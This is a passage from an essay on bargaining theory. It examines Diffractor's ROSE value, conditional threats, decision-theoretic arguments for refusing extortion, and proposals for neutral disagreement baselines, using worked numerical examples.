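The result is different when both sides have such moves. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 15 while the other gets 0. Each could extract 8, and the ROSE value was 10 each. Suppose Alice finds a way of defecting that also lowers Bob's payoff by 10 if he defects too. His best reply is now to cooperate and get 0, so she can extract 15. She gets 10 + ½(15 − 8) = 13.5 and he gets 6.5. If Bob finds the same trick, both are back at 10. If getting the trick lowered a player's payoff by 1, both would want it whatever the other did, and they would end up with 9 each. This wastes 2 in total, less than the CoCo value encouraged with Bob's device.

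Once both players have threats that leave the other no better reply than giving in, each can extract its highest payoff. Write a1 and a2 for those payoffs. The formula becomes:

Alice's ROSE value = ½a1 + ½(M − a2)

Half the time Alice gets the payoff of her favourite outcome, and half the time Bob gets his and Alice gets the rest of the total. This is close to tossing a coin over whose favourite outcome happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, a coin toss between (15, 0) and (0, 15) without payments would give each player 7.5 on average. The payments recover the rest of the total, because the players cooperate and use the toss only to decide who pays whom.

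Without money, the same substitution turns the condition for a ROSE equilibrium into the condition for a ROSE point in a bargaining problem, which is that the players' weighted losses from their best payoffs are equal. Diffractor noticed the resemblance and found it somewhat reassuring, since a ROSE point is at least as good for both players as the random-dictator point. The random-dictator payoffs therefore limit how badly an arms race can go, but they can be low for a player who was doing well before anyone had threats.

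### Pay or else

A threat that demands money gets around much of this protection. In the field example, the ROSE value gave Alice 50 and Bob 40, whether or not Bob had his device for taking 200 from her. Suppose Bob adds a coin slot to the device, so that Alice now has the move of paying him 200 dollars, and the device goes off unless she does.

If Bob has the initiative, he keeps the field and sets the device. Alice can then pay 200 or lose 200, so she pays (ignoring the extra cent needed to make paying strictly better). After his move, the largest total is 40 and her best payoff is −200, so he can extract 240. She can still extract 50 when she has the initiative. Her ROSE value is 45 + ½(50 − 240) = −50, and Bob's is 140. The coin slot gains Bob 100 dollars at Alice's expense, the same amount the plain button gained him under the CoCo value.

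This doesn't break the cap, because Bob's highest payoff rises from 40 to 240 once the game includes a move by which Alice hands him 200. It also doesn't contradict Diffractor's proof that letting the players pay each other as an ordinary move changes nothing, because the payments in that proof don't trigger anything. Diffractor doesn't discuss a device of this kind. The device suggests that the limit on conditional threats is much weaker than the bus example makes it look, because a threat that wins money can win as much as the harm.

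### The same payoffs with a lock

One reader of the ROSE post asked whether conditional threats should count as threats, and gave the example of defending one's home. The bus payoffs also fit an example of this kind. Bob has 20, and Alice has some gold that is worth 10 to her and 30 to him. The payoffs to Alice and Bob are (0, 50) if he steals it and (10, 20) if he doesn't. Alice then learns to guard the gold, so that Bob would lose 50 by trying to steal it.

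The numbers are all the same as with the log, so the ROSE value is again (5, 45). The reader thought it reasonable for Bob to use the gold, since he can do more with it, and to pay Alice what it was worth to her. Bob pays her the full 10 in the order where she has the initiative, but in the other order he takes the gold and pays nothing, so on average she gets half its value. A payoff of 5 will seem too high to people who think Alice shouldn't profit from blocking the road and too low to people who think she is entitled to her gold.

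Conditional harm is also hard to distinguish from a conditional favour, as another reader pointed out in a review of the post. Suppose Alice, instead of blocking the direct road, can send Bob extra passengers worth 50 to him if he goes past the café. The options are then (0, 50) and (10, 70), and she can extract 80 − 70 = 10, the same as with the log. Reducing Bob's payoff by 50 on one road is equivalent to taking 50 from him on both roads and giving it back on the other. The loss common to both roads doesn't affect the formula's result, which leaves only the favour.

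### The successor that nobody has seen

Diffractor ended the post by asking for a variant that handles conditional threats better, or a proof that none exists. In the comments, Diffractor first mentioned a candidate that seemed "threat-resistant in a dramatically stronger sense than ROSE", but withdrew it in an edit because it turned out to be vulnerable to conditional threats. Diffractor claimed in the same edit that its replacement "provably evades the conditional-threat issue".

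The comment doesn't include the rule or the proof, and none of the later posts listed on Diffractor's page discusses bargaining. ProgramCrafter's two proposed variants don't target conditional threats either. Unless Diffractor or someone else has published the rule somewhere less obvious, the only support for the claim is one sentence, and the first contender also looked right for a while.

The lock could be a first test of such a rule. If the rule uses only payoffs and gives Alice nothing for the log, it must also give her nothing for guarding her gold.

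### The baker's bread

Another commenter on the ROSE post had the opposite complaint, that the rule gives too little to people who are useful. Bob is a baker who has already made a loaf worth 4 dollars to Alice. He can give it to her or throw it away, and he doesn't care which. With Alice's payoff first, the options are (4, 0) and (0, 0).

Only Bob has a choice, and he can earn nothing by himself, so his ROSE value is 0 and Alice's is 4. She pays him a cent for the loaf, and the commenter asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way. The CoCo value would give each of them 2.

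Threat resistance alone is enough to produce this result. If Bob had no bin and could only hand over the loaf, (4, 0) would be the only possible outcome. Suppose he also had a free button that destroys up to 4 dollars of Alice's utility. Pressing it fully would give (0, 0), the same payoffs as binning the loaf. By the axiom, the button can't change the division, so Bob gets nothing for leaving it alone. Described this way, Bob's demand to be paid for not binning the loaf is a threat like any other.

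Another way to describe the sale is that Alice and Bob each name a price, and the loaf changes hands only if they name the same one. Otherwise both get 0.

- If Alice has the initiative, she names a price of 0. The total after her move is 4 and Bob can get nothing by himself, so she can extract 4.
- If Bob has it, he names a price of 4. Alice gets 0 whether she agrees or not, so he can extract 4.

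The ROSE value is 2 + ½(4 − 4) = 2 for each, and the price is 2 dollars. The earlier widget sale, where the price was halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits, was a game of this form.

Bob gets more in the second game because consent covers the price, so he can commit to "4 dollars or no bread", a conditional threat that the rules include among his ordinary moves. Giving Alice a right to refuse isn't enough. Suppose that Bob either gives her the loaf or throws it away, and Alice takes or refuses it, with no price in their moves. If Bob commits to giving it, she takes it for nothing, so he can extract 0 and Alice still keeps the whole 4.

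A vending machine that holds a loaf until Alice pays gives her 4 minus the price if she pays and 0 if she doesn't. A device that lowers her payoff by 4 unless she pays gives her minus the price if she pays and −4 if she doesn't. Her payoffs in the two cases differ only by a constant of 4, so any rule that satisfies shift invariance has to reward Bob equally for both, even though most people would call the first a shop and the second extortion.

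So whether withholding the bread counts as a threat depends on how somebody writes down the game, and using the ROSE value doesn't correct a bad description. Under the ROSE value, Bob's refusal counts as destruction if only Bob acts in the game, but as an ordinary failure to agree if the sale is a move the two make together at a price.

### What the upper cap means

The baker's cent is also an example of the upper cap, under which no player gets more than its highest payoff in the game without payments. Bob would still earn only a cent if the loaf were worth 4,000 dollars to a starving Alice. Diffractor wasn't sure how to interpret the cap, and thought it reasonable to expect a player who can help others enormously, but gains little directly, to get a lot in return.

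Working through conditional threats led to an interpretation of the cap as a limit on the damage that the player with the initiative can do. It holds Alice to 10 in the bus example, however terrible the spikes. The CoCo value has no such limit, and Bob's free device in the field raised him to 165 even though his highest payoff was 40. The cap also keeps Bob at 0 in the first version of the bakery. A rule that raised the cap for players who help others would need a way to recognize help, and the lock and vending machine examples both suggest that the payoffs don't provide one.

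The limit does less harm to Bob if he has some use for what he is giving up. If eating the loaf is worth 1.50 to him, Alice has to pay him 1.50. Under the ROSE value, Bob always receives exactly what the favour costs him.

### Agreeing before the oven is on

The commenter who raised the problem also suggested a solution. Before baking, Bob phones Alice, tells her that the ingredients cost 1 dollar, and asks how much she wants the bread. He can now either bake and hand over the loaf, which gives (4, −1), or not bake, which gives (0, 0). His best payoff by himself is 0, and the largest total is 3. Alice gets 3 and commits to paying him 1 dollar, plus a cent.

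So Bob recovers his costs if the game includes all of them. If he could have earned 2 dollars in the time it takes to bake, not baking gives (0, 2), and Alice has to pay 3. But he earns no more than he could have elsewhere, and the division depends on when they bargain. If they bargain after he bakes, he has already spent his dollar, and his cooperation is worth only a cent under the rule. A baker who expects this won't bake, and the two lose the 3 dollars they could have shared.

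Economists call this the hold-up problem, and the CoCo value has a milder form of it. It would split the 4 dollars equally after the baking, leaving Bob a profit of 1 dollar, so he would bake. If the loaf were worth only 1.50 to Alice, his half would be 0.75, less than the ingredients cost, and he wouldn't bake even though baking would make the pair 0.50 better off. Under the ROSE value he never bakes without a commitment from Alice, because the cent he would receive never covers the ingredients.

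The commitment is harder to arrange if Alice doesn't know whether she will want bread. If the chance is 50 per cent, she could promise Bob 1.01 whatever happens, or 2.02 only if she wants the loaf. Either promise covers his costs on average. The commenter thought the second made more sense if she pays in cash and drives into town only when she wants bread. But by then the loaf already exists and Bob has no other use for it, so Alice would offer him only a cent if she hadn't committed to the higher price.

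The problem gets worse if how much Alice wants the loaf can vary. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth $4 or $0.80 to her. Baking is worthwhile, because the loaf is worth $2.40 on average and costs $1. Paying $1 in advance works fine. If she pays on the day, she won't pay more than $0.80 when she only slightly wants the loaf, so she must pay at least $1.20 when she really wants it for Bob to cover his costs on average. He also breaks even if she pays less in the first case and correspondingly more in the second, up to nothing and $2. Wherever the payments fall in that range, when Alice really wants the loaf she would prefer to pay less now and more in the other case.

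Bob may also be unable to tell which Alice is in the shop. He can't charge everybody 0.80, since that doesn't cover the ingredients, and at any higher price only the keen Alice buys. She comes half the time, so he has to charge 2 dollars, and on the other days he throws away a loaf that was worth 0.80 to someone. The ROSE formula assumes that both players know all the payoffs, so it doesn't cover this case. Kalai and Kalai extended the CoCo value to players with private information, but Diffractor left open how to do the same for the ROSE value.

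## Whether refusing threats is a rational policy

Nobody has to bargain by the ROSE value. Bob can threaten to press his button whatever the formula awards him, and once he has made the threat, Alice may be better off paying than refusing. A threat-resistant rule is useful to her only if she has a reason to follow it at that point.

### The case for refusing

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher has the AI's source code, can predict exactly how it will behave, and has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once the virus is out, the AI has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. But the researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the AI is nearly certain to pay.

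Once the virus is out, paying costs the trader 100 million and refusing costs it 150 million, so a trader that compares its options at that point pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A trader that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing.

The argument for refusing assumes that people make threats because they expect them to work, and that they can predict whether a particular target would give in. If both assumptions are true, nobody has a motive to threaten a target with a policy of refusing.

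The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the researcher always attacks a trader that would pay and sometimes, by mistake, attacks one that would refuse. Paying costs 100 million every time, while refusing costs 150 million each time the researcher makes a mistake. Refusing is cheaper as long as the researcher attacks fewer than two-thirds of the traders that would refuse.

The trader that pays is following causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, which evaluates an action only by its effects. The researcher has already released the virus, and refusing can't change that. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, an agent instead chooses a policy, which is a plan covering every situation it might meet. The agent judges how well each policy would do overall, before taking into account which situation it is actually in.

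Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a related theory. Write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, P for its beliefs and G for its map of what depends on what. Each theory picks the action a that makes one of these expected values as large as possible:

Causal: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" means changing one thing and working out what else would change as a result. A causal agent changes its physical act and holds fixed what it has seen, including the virus. A functional agent changes the output of its decision procedure. The researcher predicted the trader by working through the same procedure, so the prediction changes too, and when a functional agent imagines refusing, it imagines a world in which the researcher probably never released the virus.

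The theory needs a map of these dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to construct one from observation. They call this perhaps its largest open problem. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper, raises a related difficulty. The agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

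### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also rejects the advice itself. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of one dollar. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but is sometimes wrong, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that you should pay. People who refuse are blackmailed less often, but you are already being blackmailed, and your choice can't change that.

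He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. Even the claim that refusers do better depends on what one measures. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but people who would refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer blackmailers.

Somebody choosing a bargaining policy in advance has reason to care about how policies compare over a lifetime. But Schwarz points out that the result of this comparison depends on who else is around. If somebody sets out to punish people who follow functional decision theory, those people will do worse than everyone else.

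He also notes that a person can refuse blackmail without any new decision theory. Someone who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. So the case for having a reputation for refusing doesn't depend on which decision theory is right. But Alice does need one of these reasons to refuse, because otherwise Bob can predict that she will pay once he has threatened her.

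### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky's simpler argument, quoted at length in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), is that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock would, because it can always behave like a rock.

A variant of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (10 each if both cooperate, 7 each if both defect, and 15 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects) adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. Each player is a program that can read the other's code. Bob's program defects if Alice cooperates and chooses Nuke otherwise. Alice can get 0 by cooperating or −100 by doing anything else.

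If Alice were a rock with "defect" written on it, Bob would have no reason to write this program. He would defect, and both would get 7. Yudkowsky concludes that Alice gains from being able to respond to an offer, such as a move from 7 each to 10 each, but not from being able to respond to a threat. He allows one exception, for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

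CronoDAS, the LessWrong user who posted the quotation, replied that an extortionist could have a good reason to nuke a rock. If the extortionist's other victims see that even rocks get nuked, they have no reason to make themselves as unresponsive to threats as a rock. Destroying the occasional rock is then worthwhile because it keeps the others obedient.

How much this matters depends on how common such extortionists are. Suppose that a fraction x of the players Alice meets will run Bob's program whatever she does. The others run it only if it would work, and otherwise cooperate with her. If Alice always gives in, everybody runs it and she gets 0. If she always refuses, her average payoff is:

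10(1 − x) − 100x = 10 − 110x

Refusing is better as long as x is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A similar calculation in one reply to *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, using different payoffs, gave a threshold of 7.27 per cent, and the reply's author thought that extortionists of this kind would be rarer than that. The threshold falls as the weapon becomes more destructive. If Nuke gave both players −1,000, refusing would be better only if fewer than 1 per cent of the players were determined to use it.

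Some threateners follow a routine without considering whether their target will give in. In a discussion called *Blackmail, continued*, a commenter compares American prosecutors to a short computer script. The prosecutors threaten defendants with many charges, then treat those who plead guilty leniently and the rest harshly. Another commenter answers that prosecutors ultimately follow the script because it works. If that's right, defendants might end the practice if they all refused, but a defendant who refuses alone just gets a longer sentence.

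Some people do harm because they enjoy it. By the informal test, they aren't making a threat, just as Bob wasn't when he played the drums for fun. Refusing to pay them doesn't remove their motive, so Alice may do better to pay. But if she pays everyone who seems to enjoy hurting her, extortionists will pretend to enjoy it or hire someone who does.

### Giving in some of the time

In 2024 Mikhail Samin proposed a policy that reduces the harm from meeting somebody who can't be deterred. The threatened player gives in at random, often enough to avoid most of the damage but not so often that the threatener gains by making the threat. This extends Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair offers with a limited probability.

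Suppose Bob would get f from a fair deal, g if Alice gives in to his threat and h if he carries it out. If she gives in with probability p, the threat earns him less than the fair deal as long as:

p·g + (1 − p)·h < f, or p < (f − h) / (g − h)

In the nuclear game, a fair deal gives Bob 10, a successful threat gives him 15 and carrying it out gives him −100. Alice can therefore give in with any probability below 110/115, about 95.7 per cent, and Bob will still do worse on average by threatening her than by accepting the fair deal. If she gives in at close to that rate, she loses a little over 4 on average against an extortionist who can't be deterred, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. This policy beats always giving in as long as fewer than about 70 per cent of the players she meets are such extortionists, whereas the limit for always refusing was 9 per cent.

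The improvement depends on the threatener losing something by carrying out the threat. In the field example, the ROSE value gives Bob 40, and he also gets 40 if he keeps the field and presses his free button. If 40 is his fair share, f and h are equal, and under the formula Alice never gives in. Something similar applies to an extortionist who nukes rocks to impress other victims, because he loses less by nuking them than he seems to. Samin advises refusing outright when Alice knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

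Alice also needs an idea of what deal is fair before she can calculate the probability. Samin mentions the ROSE value, the Shapley value and people's intuitive sense of fairness as possible sources.

The policy is harder to apply if a refusal doesn't end the talks. If Bob proposes taking 9 dollars out of 10, Alice might accept about half the time and otherwise refuse, after which he offers an equal split and she accepts. Bob then expects about 7 dollars, so he does better by starting with the unfair offer than by offering an equal split at once. Samin's answer is that Alice should refuse every offer until Bob has made his best one, and randomize only then. A commenter objected that Bob might have an honest reason to improve his offer after that, such as finding that his alternative is worse than he expected. Nobody in the exchange found a policy that allows for this without letting Bob take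 advantage of it.

Another commenter asked what Alice should do if a boulder is rolling towards her. She should obviously get out of the way, but then extortionists have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that she should avoid natural boulders but not give way to people who turned themselves into boulders to influence her. This works only if Alice can tell the two apart, as with the steering wheel thrown out of the window.

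### Bob can commit too

The argument for refusing assumes that Alice's policy is fixed and that Bob responds to it. Bob could equally fix his own policy and leave Alice to respond. In the version of the field example where pressing the button costs Bob 50, suppose they divide the money by the ROSE value if Bob makes no threat, and Bob demands what the CoCo value would give him if he does. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

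| | Bob never threatens | Bob threatens and follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives in to threats | (50, 40) | (−50, 140) |
| Alice refuses | (50, 40) | (−200, −10) |

If Bob knows that Alice will refuse, he gets 40 by making no threat and −10 by making one, so he makes none. If Alice knows that Bob will follow through, she gets −50 by giving in and −200 by refusing, so she gives in. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and neither wastes money, so efficiency is no reason to prefer one over the other.

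A commenter on Samin's post makes this objection in general terms. Alice wants a policy that doesn't depend on Bob's, so that he will adapt to it. Bob wants the same for the same reason, and if both succeed they end up at (−200, −10), as the two drivers did in Chicken. The commenter thinks that some factors, such as cooperation among the targets, could still favour the targets, but that others could favour the threateners.

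Making commitments conditional doesn't obviously help. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of something. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may commit before they find out that their demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down if that happens, but this would encourage the other to demand more, so each might prefer to make its commitment unconditional.

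The theories that recommend refusing threats can also recommend making them. Diffractor objected to the CoCo value because it relies on threats that players would regret if talks failed. A commenter on the third post of the sequence replied that an updateless agent wouldn't reason that way, because it chooses the policy that does best overall. "Go straight if the talks fail" may be that policy, because it makes the talks succeed. On this view, two updateless agents might reasonably plan for the fight on which the CoCo value is based.

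In the table, threatening is Bob's best policy if Alice gives in and his worst if she refuses. The principle of choosing the best policy doesn't determine which of them should treat the other's policy as fixed, which makes it hard to derive threat resistance from updateless reasoning alone.

Agents who refuse threats might also make them. In the story *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, creatures name numbers to claim shares of a payoff. The "funk-tunuls" stand for followers of functional decision theory and the "ceedeetees" for followers of causal decision theory. A funk-tunul who meets a ceedeetee names 9, because it knows the ceedeetee will settle for 1. A reply to *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* recommends a similar extortionist, which cooperates with its own kind and doesn't waste nukes on rocks. It does better than an extortionist that threatens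 everybody, but if the two kinds of extortionist meet, they destroy each other.

So threats could be rare in a population of refusers that is still dangerous to anyone who gives in. This gives Alice a practical reason to refuse, but it also suggests that she can't count on Bob not to threaten her until she has convinced him that she is a refuser.

### Making a failed threat less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk instead studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair. In the cases the group emphasizes, each party makes the same demands as before, but incompatible demands do less damage.

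One method is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated fight instead of having a real one. In the field example, Alice and Bob could promise that if Bob threatens and Alice refuses, he will keep the field but not press the button. They would then get (0, 40) instead of (−200, −10).

The other method is a surrogate goal. Alice appoints an agent to bargain for her and makes the agent care about something that doesn't matter to her, such as Bob painting his fence purple. The agent dislikes a purple fence about as much as it would dislike Bob pressing the button. If Bob would slightly rather paint the fence than press the button, he will threaten to paint it instead. If the agent refuses and Bob carries out his threat, Alice loses nothing.

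Neither method removes the reward for a threat. Alice's agent has to give in to the threat about the fence as often as she would have given in to the threat about the button, or Bob would go back to the button. When the agent gives in, Bob still gets his 140. He also gains a little from the arrangement, because he now loses less when he carries out a threat.

Alice would also be tempted to refuse every time, because with the simulated conflict she gets 0 by refusing and −50 by giving in. Bob would be tempted to threaten more often, because a failed threat now leaves him with the 40 he would have had without making one. The method works only if both bargain as though failure would still cause real damage.

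The agenda treats this as an unsolved problem. A party might demand 60 per cent if it expects any conflict to do little damage, even though it would have accepted 50 per cent had it known that the other side wouldn't take part. One candidate condition is that each party makes the demand it would have made if the other had declined the arrangement. A stricter one is that each makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would decline. The agenda also cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who found conditions under which each party would choose to join such an arrangement. The conditions include being able to verify how the other side would have responded to different commitments, which would be difficult for people but may be easier for programs.

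This approach suits parties who expect threats to continue. It protects Alice from the worst outcome if she and Bob both misjudge each other, which no division rule does. But it can weaken a policy of refusing threats, because the 50 Bob would lose by pressing the button helps deter him. Under Samin's formula, if Bob stood to lose that 50, Alice could give in up to a third of the time without making the threat worthwhile. If the simulated conflict spares him the loss, any chance of her giving in makes the threat worthwhile.

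### What refusing implies for the ROSE value

Anyone who accepts the argument for refusing threats has a reason to ignore Bob's free button, as the ROSE value does, but the argument goes further than the ROSE value. In the initiative game, the second player replies as a causal decision theorist would, which is why Bob paid to clear the log off the road and Alice paid to stop the device with the coin slot. In both cases, a committed refuser would have paid only some of the time or not at all.

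The argument also doesn't lead specifically to the ROSE division. In the field example, Alice could refuse every threat and still accept 25 for herself and 65 for Bob, the division that an equilibrium fallback gives. Diffractor notes that nobody has yet derived the ROSE value from more basic assumptions about agents. A derivation would have to justify Diffractor's stipulation that the second player doesn't adopt a policy in advance.

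## Whether a neutral baseline can exist

Refusing threats doesn't settle how to divide the gains from a deal, and the rules that do settle it each start from some baseline, such as staying home, an equilibrium fallback or the ideal point. A neutral baseline would have to meet three demands:

- It doesn't depend on what either side could do to hurt the other.
- It leads to a deal that leaves nobody worse off than walking away.
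- It is unique.

### Why the feasible outcomes aren't enough

No rule that computes the baseline from the feasible outcomes alone can guarantee that everybody does at least as well as by walking away. Such a rule is the obvious way to keep harm out of the baseline, because it does not depend on which outcome will happen if the talks fail.

Suppose a rule picks outcome x based only on the set of feasible outcomes. Unless x is everybody's favourite, somebody, say Bob, prefers another feasible outcome, y. Now let y be what happens if the talks fail. The set of feasible outcomes hasn't changed, so the rule still picks x, and Bob would rather walk away.

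The same thing happens when there is still something to gain from a deal. In the holiday example, suppose the rule picks (4, 3), halfway between the mountains and the coast. If the pair can't agree, Bob's mother decides, sending them to the coast nine times out of ten and otherwise keeping them at home. Disagreement is then worth (1.8, 3.6). Both would prefer a deal at (2.6, 3.7), but the rule still picks (4, 3), and Bob turns it down.

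One repair is to use the walk-away payoffs only as a minimum, but then a player can again gain by harming the other. Suppose Alice has a concert ticket worth 5 to her if the holiday falls through. The minimum then raises her payoff from 4 to 5, and Bob gets 2.5. If Bob tears up the ticket, which he has no use for, her payoff returns to 4 and his to 3, a gain of 0.5 for him.

ROSE points never leave anyone worse off than walking away would, so they too must depend on the walk-away payoffs, and some threats can change them. They also aren't always unique.

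### Baselines that come out of the rule

Some bargaining problems don't come with a disagreement point. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, describes two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and have to agree on rules about cleaning, music and guests. If they can't agree, they still have to live together, and the description of the problem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will end up in.

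Vartiainen's solution therefore picks two outcomes at once, a compromise s and a reference outcome r, where the players would supposedly end up without cooperation. Out of all pairs of feasible outcomes in which s is at least as good as r for both players, it chooses the pair that maximizes:

(s1 − r1)(s2 − r2)

The rule uses Nash's product to choose both the disagreement point, r, and the compromise. The compromise is the Nash solution with r as the disagreement point, and r is the Nash solution of the inverted problem, in which both players try to get as far below s as possible.

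Vartiainen proves that this is the only solution that satisfies four axioms, for two players and any closed, bounded and convex set of payoffs in which some outcome is better for both than some other. The axioms extend Nash's own conditions to the pair:

- **Pareto optimality.** The compromise lies on the Pareto frontier.
- **Scale invariance.** Rescaling or shifting a player's utility rescales or shifts both s and r in the same way.
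- **Symmetry.** If swapping the players leaves the set unchanged, at least one chosen pair treats them equally at both s and r.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes disappear and at least one chosen pair survives, the surviving pairs are the solution of the smaller problem.

There is exactly one pair of compromise and reference outcome whenever the set is strictly convex, meaning its boundary has no straight stretches. If the boundary has straight stretches, the rule may not narrow the choice at all. Suppose the players can get the payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) or any lottery over these. Then every point on the frontier from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a compromise, each with its own reference outcome that is worse by 1 for both players.

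Adding terrible outcomes also changes the result. In the holiday example, the rule makes home the reference outcome and picks (5, 2.5), the same as Nash's rule. If we add an outcome worth (−2, 0), in which the pair stay home and Alice is miserable, it becomes the reference outcome and the compromise moves to (4, 3), just as it did when Bob could spoil her time at home. But Bob doesn't have to be responsible here, since a burst pipe in Alice's bedroom would have the same effect if somebody included it among the feasible outcomes. A car crash worth −10 to each of them would move the compromise to the mountains, (6, 2).

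The axiom about irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent this, even though nobody wants the burst pipe. It only covers outcomes that the rule doesn't choose, and the rule chooses the burst pipe as r.

Vartiainen counts only equilibria as feasible for the roommates, which gives them some protection from threats. If Bob would lose something by carrying out a threat, doing so usually isn't an equilibrium. But he can still credibly threaten to press the button, because he doesn't mind pressing it.

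Vartiainen also describes an extension of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. It uses a straight line from the point where both players get their worst feasible payoffs to the point where both get their best. The part of the line inside the feasible set runs from r to s. In the holiday example this gives (4.29, 2.86), and adding the burst pipe changes it to (4, 3).

*Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2011) mainly studies an extended Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It identifies a large class of problems on which the solution gives a single answer, and characterizes the solution by axioms in two ways on parts of that class. The main axiom in the working-paper version is called Independence of Non-Utopia Information, which suggests that the solution should respond to the players' best payoffs and little else. In that version, the disagreement outcome is what results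 if the players don't accept the compromise. The published version allows other interpretations, including that the outcome is only a reference point.

Vartiainen complains that writers on arbitration rarely explain why anyone would implement their chosen disagreement point if the parties failed to agree. His own reference outcome, r, has the same problem. If Bob rejects the compromise, no one implements r, and Bob gets whatever he would have got anyway.

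### Worst cases and head counts

Other fields use the worst outcomes in a similar way. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) handles problems with no clear disagreement point by substituting a "dystopia point" built from the worst outcomes. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) defines the disagreement point as the one where each person gets their lowest feasible payoff. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) uses no disagreement point. It scales each person's utility so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, adds up the results, and derives this method from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice.

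All of these depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Under Dhillon and Mertens's method, with home as the worst outcome, the mountains score 1 for Alice plus 0.5 for Bob, and the coast scores 0.33 plus 1, so the mountains win by 1.5 to 1.33. If Alice's worst outcome falls to −3, she loses influence. The mountains still score 1.5, but the coast now scores 0.56 plus 1 and wins.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention a version that takes the worst payoffs only from the Pareto frontier. In the holiday example this gives a baseline of (2, 2), from which Nash's rule picks (4, 3). The burst pipe no longer matters, because it isn't on the frontier. But suppose a third destination is worth 6.1 to Alice and −50 to Bob. It is on the frontier, since no other outcome gives Alice as much. The baseline falls to (2, −50), and Nash's rule now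 picks the mountains, so Alice gains 2 even though the pair will never go to the third destination.

One rule avoids the problem by considering how many outcomes are worse, not how much worse they are. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) gives the example of the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus choosing a policy between 0 and 1, with Caesar preferring lower values and Bibulus higher ones. A policy's score for a consul is the share of all policies that he likes no better than that one. The compromise is the policy for which the lower of the two scores is highest, which here is 0.5.

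Suppose we add a batch of new policies that both consuls like less than this compromise. Before we rescale the shares to add up to 1, both of the compromise's scores rise by the size of the batch, and no other policy's scores can rise by more. So the same policy remains the compromise, however terrible the new policies are. This is better protection than any of the worst-case baselines give.

Echenique and Núñez also design a procedure that leads to the compromise even if nobody else knows the consuls' preferences. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which Caesar must choose. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.4, Bibulus can reply with everything from 0.6 to 1, and the best Caesar can then choose is 0.6. Caesar does best by offering everything from 0 to 0.5, and Bibulus picks 0.5.

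The procedure works only because Caesar can't walk away from the last set, so it fails the demand that the proof shows such a rule must fail. The rule also needs a way to measure the size of a set of policies. Suppose the consuls are choosing the side of a square garden, between 0 and 1. The compromise is 0.5 if we measure by length but about 0.71 if we measure by area, because gardens with sides below 0.71 cover half the range of areas. Echenique and Núñez allow almost any measure that both consuls share, so somebody has to pick one.

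The same kind of choice comes up in the older literature on reference functions. Gerber, in *Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims*, describes these as a way to summarize a problem's essential features. For instance, Alós Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés Vilar (2017), in *Anchoring on Utopia*, start from the ideal point instead of the worst case. Vartiainen notes that there are many possible reference functions, and that the same axioms give a different solution for each.

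*Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome* presents a 1988 model in which the bargainers supply the reference outcome themselves. They all prefer this outcome to conflict and agree that the deal should improve on it. Last year's contract might be one example. Many real negotiations probably start this way, but the approach helps only people who already agree on a reference outcome.

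### What a player would give up to control the other

Stuart Armstrong tried to take power into account directly. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he imagines a republic that spans the galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If we scale both utilities from 0 to 1 over all outcomes and maximize their sum, the slug gets a sizeable part of the galaxy's production. Armstrong thinks the republic would never accept this.

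His alternative, the Mutual Worth solution, treats a trade as an exchange of influence over each other's decisions. It scales each player's utility to 0 at the default, which is what happens without a deal, and to 1 at the outcome the player would choose if it also controlled the other's decisions. The players then maximize the sum. The slug would gain enormously from controlling the republic, so the scaling divides its utility by a huge number. The republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so its utility dominates the sum.

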